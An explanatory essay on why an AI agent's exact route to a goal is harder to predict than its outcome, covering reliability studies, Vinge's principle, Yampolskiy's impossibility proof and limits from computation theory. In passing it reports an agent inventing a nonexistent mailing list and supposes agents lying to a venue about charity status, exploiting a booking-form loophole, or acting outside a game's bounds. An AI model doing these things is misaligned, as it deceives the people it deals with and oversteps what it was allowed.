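# Why it is hard to predict how an AI system will reach a goal in a complex, open-ended environment

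## What it means to predict an AI system's route to a goal

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing actions one at a time, seeing the result of each before choosing the next. Most current agents combine a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, with software that turns the model's output into web searches, emails, payments or computer commands. People who give an agent a goal can often predict whether it will succeed, but they find it much harder to predict which steps it will take and what those steps will cause.

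Researchers and companies use the word "agent" loosely, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. OpenAI's definition centres on tasks that a system completes independently for a user, while Anthropic's centres on a language model that directs its own process and tool use. Under Anthropic's definition, the developer leaves the choice of steps to the model, so some uncertainty about those steps is built into the product. Users notice this uncertainty. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants hesitated to instruct an agent because they could not tell how much it would do.

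Suppose an office manager asks an agent to book a venue for 40 people on a Friday evening in March, for at most $1,500. That request is the goal. The environment is everything the agent can affect or be affected by, including venue websites, an email account, a company card, venue staff, and other customers who want the same rooms. An action is a single step, such as a search, an email, or a payment. The route, which researchers also call a trajectory, is the sequence of actions and resulting situations from when the agent receives the request to when it stops. A run is one complete attempt.

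The outcome is the situation at the end of the route, which can differ from what the agent reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems, gives the example of an agent that finishes by saying it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the office manager, it is whether a room is ready on Friday.

### Four targets of prediction

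Someone could predict the outcome of the venue task, such as whether the office manager will have a room for 40 within budget. They could also predict the kinds of steps the agent will take, such as searching the web, writing to several venues, comparing prices and paying a deposit, without predicting their order. Or they could predict the exact route, including every search and every recipient in sequence. Predictions of outcomes and of kinds of steps are called coarse-grained because they leave out the exact steps.

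A fourth target of prediction is downstream consequences, which are effects on people or systems outside the task, often after the agent has stopped. A small restaurant might hold its back room because of the agent's tentative enquiry and turn away a birthday party. Thirty venues might each spend fifteen minutes preparing a quotation when only one can get the booking. The office manager could get a good room and never learn of these effects.

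Even the outcome must be defined before it can be predicted. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 handled a flight booking and found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test counted the run as a failure, although the customer came out better than under the expected solution. A prediction that Claude would help the customer would have been right, but a prediction that it would pass the test would have been wrong.

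In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent agents are when they repeat a task, comparing their outcomes, the types of action they take and the order of those actions. They gave 15 models the same tasks five times each, some from a general-assistant test with web browsing and files, and others from a simulated customer-service desk. For outcomes, a task scored 1 if the agent always succeeded or always failed, and 0 if it succeeded half the time. For types of action, the researchers compared how often each type appeared in each pair of runs. For order, they counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into the other's. They found a pattern they call "what but not when", in which agents reproduced their mix of actions much better than its order.

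Outcomes repeated only modestly, so they may not always be the easy part to predict. Repeatability is not the same as forecasting success, and nobody in the study forecast routes, but it does limit how accurate forecasts made from the task alone can be. If five runs take five different orders, a single predicted order can match at most one of them.

Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is predictable arises because people are trying to predict different things. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as the inability to foresee precisely and consistently which specific actions a system will take to reach its goal, even when the goal is known. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is instead about forecasting measurable results, such as success and safety. One of its examples is a self-driving car about to leave for the mountains in rain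 and fog, free to choose its roads and driving style. The passengers want to know whether they will arrive safely. The paper argues that anticipating every step is impractical and may be undesirable, since AI systems are wanted for producing things people could not have produced themselves.

Predicting whether an AI system will reach its goal is enough only when the route doesn't matter, and for many tasks it does. For example, an agent that pays deposits at three venues and then cancels two reaches the same outcome as one that pays a single deposit. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent is harder to audit for compliance with rules when its sequence of actions varies.

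### Non-linear, exploratory and open-ended environments

An environment is non-linear when a small difference at one step makes a large difference later. If a venue's reply arrives an hour late, the agent may already have paid a deposit elsewhere, which changes everything that follows. Chaos is the extreme case, in which tiny errors in describing the starting point grow until a forecast is useless. An environment is exploratory when the agent discovers its options only by acting. For example, it may learn that a church hall exists only when the manager of a fully booked pub mentions it in a reply.

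Booking a venue is both non-linear and exploratory, but either property can occur without the other. Chess is non-linear, since one pawn move can decide a game, but it isn't exploratory, because the rules define every legal move in advance. Looking for a document in an unfamiliar filing cabinet is exploratory, but the order of opening the drawers hardly matters.

A real attempt at a similar task shows them together. In AI Digest's public project, the AI Village, several agents with their own computers pursue a shared goal. One goal, from 15 May 2025, was *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's model o3 took charge of finding a venue and started from a budget that did not exist. Another agent negotiated with a venue by email, then learned that it cost $7,500. The agents turned to free venues, got no answer from a library,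 and considered phoning it, although they had no way to make calls. A visitor to their chat pointed out that they could book online. On day 20 the organisers asked them to stop searching and choose a park, and 23 people came to the event.

The same run contains a clear example of non-linearity. o3 mentioned a mailing list of 93 people that it had made up, and all four agents then spent four days looking for the file, while humans repeatedly told them that it had never existed. Because this is a single run in which people intervened throughout, we can't tell from it how often such detours happen. But even a correct forecast of the kind of step, such as "the agents will look for a venue", would have revealed little about the route.

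An open-ended environment keeps producing new situations and possible actions, and nobody can list them all beforehand. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) notes that closed systems can also be complex, but open-ended ones leave room for true novelty because what an agent might do or observe at a given moment is practically unbounded.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines the idea formally. It considers a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, scientific papers or game strategies, and an observer who tries to predict them. Here ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing only the first t, and E is the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold.

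- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The novelty condition means that an observer who stops learning will always later meet something harder to predict than what came before. The learnability condition means that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given artifact. A television showing random static meets only the learnability condition, because the viewer learns the statistics of static and then sees nothing new. If someone keeps switching the television to an arbitrary new channel, the viewer may be surprised each time, but earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so learnability fails.

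On this definition, open-endedness depends on the observer, who supplies both the predictions and the measure of error. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find each design new but would learn nothing from it. A student of aerospace engineering is surprised by the designs and learns from them, while an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft understands them without being surprised. The system is open-ended only for the student. Open-endedness also depends on the time span considered. For AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on billions of variants of simulated tasks, novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

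Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, conclude from the novelty condition that open-ended systems are intrinsically unpredictable. The inference is sound but close to circular, since growing prediction error is half of the definition of open-endedness. Whether a particular agent meets that definition is a separate, factual question. Hughes and colleagues held that language models trained on a fixed body of data do not meet it, at least for an observer able to model that data. Sheth and colleagues place today's agents, which have memories and tools, somewhere on a continuum. Because of the learnability condition, a forecast revised as the run unfolds can be much better than one made at the start.

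Zhu and Van Roy (2026) propose a competing definition in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. They object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They call an environment open-ended if an agent can keep improving its reward there only by continually acquiring useful information. Specifically, the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to reach a given level of reward must grow in proportion to time. An unlimited supply of options does not guarantee this. In a standard model with infinitely many options whose pay-offs are independent, they prove that the quantity grows no faster than the logarithm of time, roughly because trying one option reveals nothing about the rest. Similarly, ten thousand interchangeable meeting rooms would take a long time to search but would not make the environment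 open-ended. The definition from Hughes and colleagues is more convenient for forecasting routes because it is stated in terms of prediction error, but the objection is a good reason not to call every large search open-ended.

### Two calculations

Suppose the venue agent takes 50 steps and has 20 plausible actions at each. It then has 20⁵⁰ possible routes, or about 10⁶⁵, which is too many for a forecaster to consider one by one.

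Suppose a forecaster predicts an agent's next action correctly 95% of the time, given that every earlier forecast was right. The chance of predicting all 50 actions correctly is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. To have an even chance, the forecaster would need to be right 98.6% of the time at each step. If the task took 200 steps, 95% accuracy would give a chance of about one in 28,500. The same multiplication applies to an agent's own reliability. Anthropic notes that an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

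These numbers can overstate how hard prediction is. The figure of 10⁶⁵ counts every plausible action equally, but real agents choose some actions much more often than others. If an agent takes the obvious action at 40 of the steps and chooses between two actions at each of the other ten, only 1,024 routes are possible. The 8% comes from a very strict test, in which one wrong guess makes the whole forecast wrong. A forecaster who watches the run and predicts only the next action each time, with the same 95% accuracy, gets an average of 47.5 of the 50 right.

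Many routes can lead to the same outcome. An agent can write to ten venues in 3,628,800 different orders, and if it always books the cheapest suitable room, every order leads to the same booking. A forecaster could then be almost certain of the booking while having practically no chance of predicting the route. Yampolskiy writes that there are "infinitely many paths to every desirable state of the world", and adds that the great majority of them are undesirable and unsafe. He gives no argument for that proportion, but whatever it is, routes to the same booking can differ in their side effects, such as whose birthday party loses its room.

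### Sources of unpredictability

Several different things can defeat a forecast, and they call for different remedies.

The most ordinary source of unpredictability is ignorance of the system. The office manager has not read the agent's built-in instructions and does not know what it remembers from earlier tasks. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* accounts for this by measuring unpredictability as the lowest average error that any predictor can reach with a fixed amount of data and computing. More study or a better method can therefore make the same agent more predictable.

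Studying an AI system more closely does not remove the uncertainty that comes from random sampling. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and the software usually picks one at random, so two runs of the same request can differ as early as the first email. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 70%, and its average squared error is still 0.21. Rabanser and colleagues turned off random sampling for every model that allowed it and still found variation between runs, which they attribute to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and the changing load on shared servers.

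A forecast that was right about the agent can still fail because the environment changes, for example if another customer books the room the agent would have chosen. In June 2026 the AI Village held a second event, with newer models. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* records that the agents chose a venue on the first day, from two that a human organiser offered them. It also records that one agent dropped out on the day of the event because Anthropic had suspended access to its model under a US government export-control directive, which nobody could have foreseen by studying the agents. An AI model wrote that account, and AI Digest warns that it may contain inaccuracies.

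An agent that is no cleverer than the forecaster can still be hard to predict if it searches more options. An agent that can read 400 venue listings in a few minutes may choose one that the office manager would never have reached. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that, in a rich domain, a system less competent than people overall may still surprise them by searching a part of the possibilities that they handle badly.

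An AI system can be hard to predict because it is more competent than the forecaster. Theorists have discussed this source of unpredictability most, usually under the name of Vinge's principle, the claim that one cannot predict exactly what an agent smarter than oneself will do. The difficulty would remain even if the forecaster had complete access to the system, sampling were switched off and the environment did not change. It hardly arises when the task is booking a room, because an experienced events organiser would recognise every good move the agent could make.

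## The argument that a stronger player's moves cannot be predicted but its success can

Vinge's principle began as a problem in writing fiction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, reprints Vinge's account. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who contributed heavily to Arbital, turned the lesson into a rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author would have to be just as smart to really know how such a character would think.

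Authors can make a character seem intelligent by planting a useful object in an early chapter, choosing only puzzles that the character can solve, or deciding that a clever-sounding plan works. They can also spend months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, as the novelist Larry Niven observed. Someone forecasting a real agent can't arrange the world to suit the forecast, but can sometimes spend longer on a decision than the agent did.

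Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence by 2030 and concluded that people could know almost nothing about the future beyond that point. Vinge described science-fiction writers as already feeling "an opaque wall across the future". Yudkowsky makes the much narrower claim that people cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do but may be able to predict what it will achieve.

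### Deep Blue and the drive to the airport

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the argument with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. If an amateur could predict Deep Blue's move in any position, the amateur could play those moves and be as good as Deep Blue. Since amateurs are much worse than Deep Blue, they can't predict all its moves. Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to do so when they built a player better than themselves.

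They could still predict that it would try to win, because they had written the criterion it used to choose moves. Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of a capable agent's actions and more sure of the outcome.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play, and to predictions made without the help of a machine. This excludes tic-tac-toe, where anyone who knows the basic strategy can draw against a perfect opponent and can predict that draw, though not always which of several equally good squares the opponent will choose.

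In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves, and in any position he would make the same guess at a good move for both. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore affects only his forecast of the result, in which he gives a higher probability to final positions where Kasparov has won.

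The same essay describes a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving. That confidence requires believing that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough to do it, and knows the city. The friend doesn't have to be smarter than the visitor, so an agent doesn't need superior intelligence for its steps to be unpredictable and its outcome predictable.

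A reader's comment under the essay explains why, using a thermostat. Someone who sets a room to 20°C can predict its temperature for weeks, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat keeps the temperature the same by adjusting the heating to cancel out these changes. Similarly, the friend who meets a closed road takes another one. A forecaster who knows that an agent keeps correcting its course can predict where it will end up without knowing what it will have to correct for.

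### RandomBlue

Arbital's thought experiment about a chess player called RandomBlue separates what an amateur knows about Deep Blue's moves from what the amateur knows about its ability. Before each turn, the amateur assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to those probabilities, so if the amateur gives a move a 30% chance, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time. The amateur therefore has the same forecast for both players in any given position, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

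The amateur's probabilities don't have to be wrong for this to happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time. If there are 20 legal moves, an amateur who knows nothing about chess strategy can be well calibrated by giving each one 5%, since exactly one of them will be played. RandomBlue would then play completely at random.

A single move can show how Deep Blue and RandomBlue differ. Suppose Deep Blue could give away its queen. The amateur sees no point in the move but allows a 2% chance that it is the best one for a reason they can't see. If Deep Blue always finds the best move, the amateur's probability that it will sacrifice the queen is also 2%. RandomBlue will make the same sacrifice 2% of the time, whether or not it works. So if Deep Blue gives up its queen, the amateur should conclude that the sacrifice works and expect to lose sooner, but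 if RandomBlue does, the chance that it works is still only 2%, and the amateur can take the queen.

These small chances add up over a game. If RandomBlue has a 2% chance of a disastrous move on each of 40 turns, it will make at least one in about 55% of games. Deep Blue also plays moves that look just as disastrous, but only when they are good.

The amateur can consistently make identical forecasts of every move and opposite forecasts of the result, even though the moves determine the result. The amateur knows the rules of chess but can't work out everything that follows from them. The amateur also believes that Deep Blue's choice of a move is strong evidence that the move is good, and the probabilities assigned to the moves don't include that belief. The same forecasts would be inconsistent for a reasoner with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of Deep Blue's program. That reasoner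 could work out Deep Blue's next move and give it a probability of 100%, so RandomBlue would play exactly like Deep Blue.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in 2025 on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the question *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* Their example is Stockfish 17, a current chess program. They describe a stronger player as knowing more truths about the possible games of chess, so its surprising moves reveal facts that the weaker player did not know. They write that the smarter an AI system acting in the real world is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal.

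### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy presents the unpredictability of actions as a formal impossibility result, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the proof word for word. It is a proof by contradiction, with five steps:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
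4. This is a contradiction, because a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
5. So the supposition was false, and nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.

The proof has to assume that the person can predict every decision. If it assumed only some, the argument would fail, because even a beginner can predict a champion's move when the champion is in check and has one legal move. The contradiction therefore shows only that the person will get at least one decision wrong, which still allows forecasts that are right 99% of the time. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance and says that unpredictability only limits how much better, but his proof gives no figure for that limit.

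A forecaster who correctly predicts nine in ten of Deep Blue's moves still misses about four in a 40-move game. Those four may decide the game if they are the moves where Deep Blue saw further than the forecaster.

Someone who can predict a decision can make the same decision only if the prediction is detailed enough. Anyone who predicts a chess move can play it, but predicting that an AI system will prove a theorem isn't enough to write the proof. The argument therefore doesn't rule out less detailed predictions, even ones that are always right.

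The argument's weakest step is the inference that anyone who can make the same decisions as a system must be equally smart. Someone with a copy of a chess program could run it on the same position and read off the move. A reader's comment on Arbital's page about Vinge's principle similarly asks whether a person could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. In principle, that person could predict every move without becoming a better chess player in any ordinary sense. Counting the person and the paper together as being as smart as Deep Blue would remove the contradiction, because the definition compares a superintelligence with people, not with people carrying out its program.

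Arbital's condition that the prediction be made without machine aid rules out using a copy of the program, and a time limit would rule out working through its calculations on paper. Yampolskiy's proof contains neither condition. Even so, a copy would help less outside chess. To predict how an agent will book a venue, the copy would need to receive the same emails from venues as the agent, and nobody has written those emails yet. The theory of computation deals with the separate question of whether anyone can find out what a program will do more quickly than by running it.

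People can also predict a player's decisions from habit. Someone who has seen a grandmaster answer an opening the same way in 200 games can predict the next answer without knowing why it is good. This works until the position is new, and Yampolskiy says that unpredictability is particularly pronounced in novel domains.

With these conditions added, the argument supports only the claim that a person working without a machine and under a time limit cannot reliably predict a system's choices when they depend on an advantage the person can't see. These choices include the moves that matter most. But the claim follows from the Deep Blue argument without the formal proof, and it does not establish what share of a system's choices are of this kind.

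### Measuring surprise

Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing something. He doesn't write out a formula, but the standard one is:

S = Σ P(h | D) × log₂ [P(h | D) / P(h)]

Here P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis h before observing D, P(h | D) is its probability afterwards, and the sum is over all hypotheses. The result is in bits.

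The amateur gives the queen sacrifice a 2% chance of working and a 98% chance of failing. If Deep Blue plays it, the amateur becomes certain that it works, and the surprise is log₂(1/0.02), or about 5.6 bits. If RandomBlue plays it, the probabilities don't change, and the surprise is zero. The move is equally improbable in both games, but the amateur learns something about chess only when Deep Blue chooses it.

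The surprise also depends on how much the amateur trusts Deep Blue. Suppose the amateur thinks that, if the sacrifice would fail, Deep Blue still has a 0.5% chance of playing it by mistake. Then seeing the sacrifice raises the probability that it works to only 80%, and the surprise falls to about 3.8 bits.

Psychologists take a similar view of surprise in people. In *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, Maguire, Moser and colleagues argue that an observation is surprising when it undermines an existing model, not merely when it is improbable.

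Bayesian surprise is therefore a good measure of the difference between intelligence and noise, but a poor measure of unpredictability in Yampolskiy's sense, which concerns specific actions. RandomBlue's sacrifice scores zero on Bayesian surprise, even though the amateur can't predict RandomBlue's actions any better than Deep Blue's.

Yampolskiy also offers a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent, but he gives no data for it. There are counterexamples in both directions. Someone who has mastered tic-tac-toe would learn nothing from watching the most intelligent possible opponent play it, and systems less capable than people regularly surprise them.

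### Less able systems that search elsewhere

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* argues that a less able system can surprise people by searching where they don't, and suggests that most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour are of this kind.

Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest room and tries thousands of combinations on a venue's booking form. It might discover that the form charges nothing if the number of guests is zero. It could find this without any insight, by trying entries that a person would consider pointless. The office manager could have predicted the result by running the same search, and would understand it immediately after seeing it.

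The Deep Blue argument doesn't apply here. If the office manager could predict everything the agent would do, the manager could book rooms as well as the agent, which is no contradiction because the manager already can. The manager can't predict the agent's actions because of a lack of time and attention, so more testers or a second program searching the same form could improve the prediction. The agent's surprising action also gives no reason to expect success, since the venue may cancel a booking for zero guests.

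At the other extreme, people might not recognise a successful strategy even if they saw it. Arbital gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They might understand running cold river water over a surface, but without knowing the physics behind an air conditioner, they could not tell from the sketch that it would work. Arbital calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can win by using facts people don't know, through options they could neither invent nor understand in advance. Asking more people to check the agent's plan would not help much, because they would all lack the same facts.

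Arbital also uses tic-tac-toe to show how much the boundaries of a task matter. A program that can only place marks in squares can do no better than draw against a competent person. But if it could somehow use its circuits as a radio to reach the internet, it could pay a bystander to punch its opponent. The example is deliberately absurd, but the list of possible moves is complete only if the program cannot affect anything outside the game, and an agent with an email account and a company card can do that from the start.

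### What remains predictable

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's claims for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length. Both thought people could predict a good deal about a world with superhuman intelligence.

Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, he expected economic rationality to make some of their behaviour predictable. He also suggested predicting the outcome from the superintelligence's values. People will build the first superintelligence, so they can influence what it values, and it will then have the power to rearrange the world to suit those values. A forecaster could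 list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time, and work out which state of the world would best satisfy each.

Nielsen called it "ridiculous" to say that people could make no useful predictions, and suggested starting with what the laws of physics exclude. Yampolskiy quotes a similar argument that people know the rules of chemistry well enough to be confident that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions.

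Vinge conceded part of this. He now claimed that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he admitted he had no decisive argument against Hanson's view that human-level minds can understand higher ones in a general way. Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally.

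None of these predictions conflicts with Vinge's principle, because none is about an exact action. But they differ greatly in strength. Nielsen's exclusions rest on well-tested physics and hold whatever the agent wants. Bostrom's forecast from values assumes that the builders give the system the values they intend. If they fail, the forecast could be completely wrong even if it starts from a correct list of human values.

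A forecaster who doesn't know an agent's goal can still use instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals share many intermediate aims, to guess at some of its behavior. In Arbital's example, people who find superconducting cables inside an enormous alien machine could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity is for. Energy is useful for so many purposes that a well-designed machine is likely to collect and distribute it, whatever it was built to do. The same reasoning applies to money, information and computing power.

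This lets us predict kinds of steps, whereas the Deep Blue argument lets us predict only outcomes. As Arbital points out, people may be more sure of an agent's strategies than of its goals. Someone who knew only that an agent was organising an event could predict that it would look for contact details and seek permission to spend money, whether the event was a wedding or a trade fair. They could not predict whom it would contact first or how much it would spend.

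Yampolskiy goes further, calling these intermediate aims universal and saying that they reduce to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible. The example of the pipes and cables supports only a weaker claim, that some resources serve many purposes. An agent will collect more of a resource only if it plans far enough ahead and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. An agent that has to book one room by Friday has little to gain from becoming more intelligent first. The prediction best fits agents with large, long-lasting goals and few restrictions on what they may acquire.

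### From chess to open settings

When Yudkowsky and Soares apply the lesson of Stockfish to the real world, they claim only that, to the extent an AI system is good at steering, it will reach the destination it is steering toward. To use this claim, a forecaster has to establish the conditions that made the visitor confident of reaching the airport. The agent must have the expected goal, plan well enough, and know enough about its surroundings. In chess, spectators can check all of these before the game begins.

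The goal is much less certain in an open setting than in chess. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its criterion for a good position, whereas developers of language models influence behaviour through training and have no comparable written criterion to inspect. The user's request may also be vague, and Yampolskiy notes that people may know the overall goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". The prediction that an agent will reach its goal also becomes circular if observers infer that goal from the outcome, because the prediction then can't be wrong. Chess avoids this problem because its rules define a win before the game starts.

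However capable an agent is, its success also depends on whether its goal is achievable. Both players in chess start with equal forces, so the better player has every opportunity to win. But an office manager might ask an agent to book a room that doesn't exist at that price on that evening, or another customer might take the last room. A better agent could prepare for some events like this, for example by holding a second room, but it couldn't prevent all of them.

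Current agents also make many mistakes, so a surprising action may be a mistake. Suppose that 8% of an agent's actions surprise the office manager, 2% because the agent found a good option that the manager overlooked and 6% because it made a mistake. A surprising action is then three times as likely to be a mistake as a discovery, so it should usually make the manager less confident of getting the room. An amateur surprised by one of Deep Blue's moves instead becomes more confident that Deep Blue will win. In the AI Village, the other agents took o3's mailing list for a discovery when it was a mistake.

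These figures are invented, and the proportion will differ between agents and tasks. For an agent that almost never makes mistakes at a given kind of task, surprising actions would be a good sign, as they are with Stockfish. But people trust Stockfish because it has played an enormous number of games under the same rules. An agent's success at booking rooms in one city is weaker evidence that it will succeed at a task with different websites, people and criteria for success.

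Finally, a win in chess counts the same whatever moves led to it, and sacrificing a queen doesn't harm anyone. But an office manager could be certain that the agent would book a good room within budget and still not know whether it would get a discount by falsely telling the venue that the company was a charity.

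## Limits on prediction from computation theory and chaos

The office manager could ask someone to analyse the agent's program to find out whether it will ever tell a venue that the company is a charity. Mathematicians have proved that no method of analysis can answer this kind of question for every program, even though a program's text fixes what it does with any given input. Other results concern how long a prediction takes to compute, and chaos theory concerns how accurate the starting information must be. These limits apply even if the agent is no smarter than the forecaster.

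### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others don't. Yampolskiy lists Rice's theorem among the results that support the unpredictability of AI, and gives producing a specific output as an example of such a behaviour.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had such a procedure. They could write a program that applies the procedure to its own text and then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "it stops" and stopping if the answer is "it runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the procedure can't exist.

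Any program that checks whether an agent will ever send a venue the word "charity" must fail on some agents. If a checker worked on every agent, it could also determine whether any program Q eventually stops. One could build an agent that first runs Q in private and then, if Q stops, sends the word. The checker's answer for that agent would reveal whether Q stops, and Turing proved that no program can determine this for every Q.

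The checker may still work on the office manager's agent, and on nearly every agent that anyone would want to build. Rice's theorem also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". Engineers can also design an agent so that a behaviour is easy to rule out. If the software around the language model deletes the word "charity" from every outgoing email, the agent will never email that word to a venue, whatever the model writes. The agent could still write "non-profit", but only because the engineers described the unwanted behaviour badly, not because of Rice's theorem.

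The theorem does not rule out prediction when the agent has a time limit. If the agent must stop after 50 actions, someone can run it to the end on a given set of replies from venues and see what it does. Testing every possible set of replies is logically possible, but there are far too many to run with the time and computers available.

Yampolskiy quotes the researchers Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who write that Turing and Alonzo Church showed the "fundamental impossibility" of ensuring that an algorithm has certain properties without running it. This understates what analysis can do, since engineers can prove that the email filter works without sending any emails. It also overstates what running the algorithm can add, because if an agent has no time limit, a year of honest emails doesn't prove that the next one will be honest.

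Even very small programs can be impossible to analyse fully. A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer, and the Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that one with n internal states can take before stopping if it starts with a blank memory. In 2016 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Adam Yedidia showed that the standard axioms of mathematics can't determine BB(8000). Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, a collection of blog posts, reports that Elliot Glazer had brought the number of states down to 230 by October 2026. If the axioms are consistent, some machine with 230 states runs forever, but nobody can prove this from the axioms. But mathematicians look for such machines on purpose, so we can infer little from their existence about how many useful programs behave like them.

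### Processes without a shortcut

A forecaster could often learn what a program will do by running it, but would like to know sooner. This is possible for some processes. For example, if a lamp switches between on and off every second, we can work out its state after a million seconds without following each switch. It will be back in its starting state, because a million is even.

In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if the only way to predict its behaviour is to go through almost as many steps of computation as the system itself does.

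Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white, that all update together in steps. A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns a next colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Under rule 30, a cell becomes black if its left neighbour is black or if at least one of the other two cells is black, but not if both conditions hold. Starting from a single black cell, this rule produces a pattern whose centre column looks random.

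The argument for irreducibility starts from the fact that forecasters need computers, which are themselves physical systems. Wolfram (1985) points out in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that a shortcut for predicting a process requires a more sophisticated computation than the process itself. Some cellular automata can carry out any computation that a computer can, given the right starting row. No computer can be more sophisticated than these automata, so there is no general shortcut for predicting them.

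Wolfram also claimed that irreducible processes are common in nature, but he presented this as a thesis, not a theorem. Irreducibility is hard to prove even in simple cases. Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram announces $30,000 in prizes in Rule 30 contest* lists three unsolved questions, including whether calculating the nth cell of rule 30's centre column takes work at least proportional to n. Wolfram offered $10,000 for an answer after studying the rule for decades. So when Yampolskiy writes that people can't predict complex programs without running them, he is generalizing a result that researchers have proved only for some programs.

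A forecaster could still run a copy of an irreducible agent on made-up replies from venues. But there may be no method that takes less computation, which is a problem for a forecaster who wants to check a million possible sets of replies and has enough computing power for only a thousand runs.

### Predicting an irreducible process at a coarser level

Wolfram's definition concerns the exact state of a system, but forecasters usually need less detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether less detailed predictions are easier to make. For each of the 256 rules, they grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, kept only part of the information about each block, and searched for a new rule that predicted how this information would change. They accepted a new rule only if its predictions were exactly right for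 every possible starting row.

Rule 146, for example, produces a complicated pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and recorded only whether all three were black. A block is entirely black only if it and the blocks on either side were entirely black three steps earlier. Solid black stretches therefore shrink by one cell at each end per step. A forecaster can predict that a stretch of 300 black cells will be gone after about 150 steps without calculating the pattern around it.

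They found a coarser description for 240 of the 256 rules. They found none for the other 16, including Rule 30, and didn't know whether they needed more computing power or whether no such description existed.

The result for rule 110 is weaker than it sounds. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew had been proved irreducible, and *Prediction* (2010) describes it as becoming "relatively simple and predictable" at a coarse level. But their predictable description records only whether each block of five cells has the sequence white-black-white-black-white. Under rule 110 that sequence can occur only in the starting row, so the answer is no for every block in every later row. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this description trivial, and it gives no other information about how the cells change.

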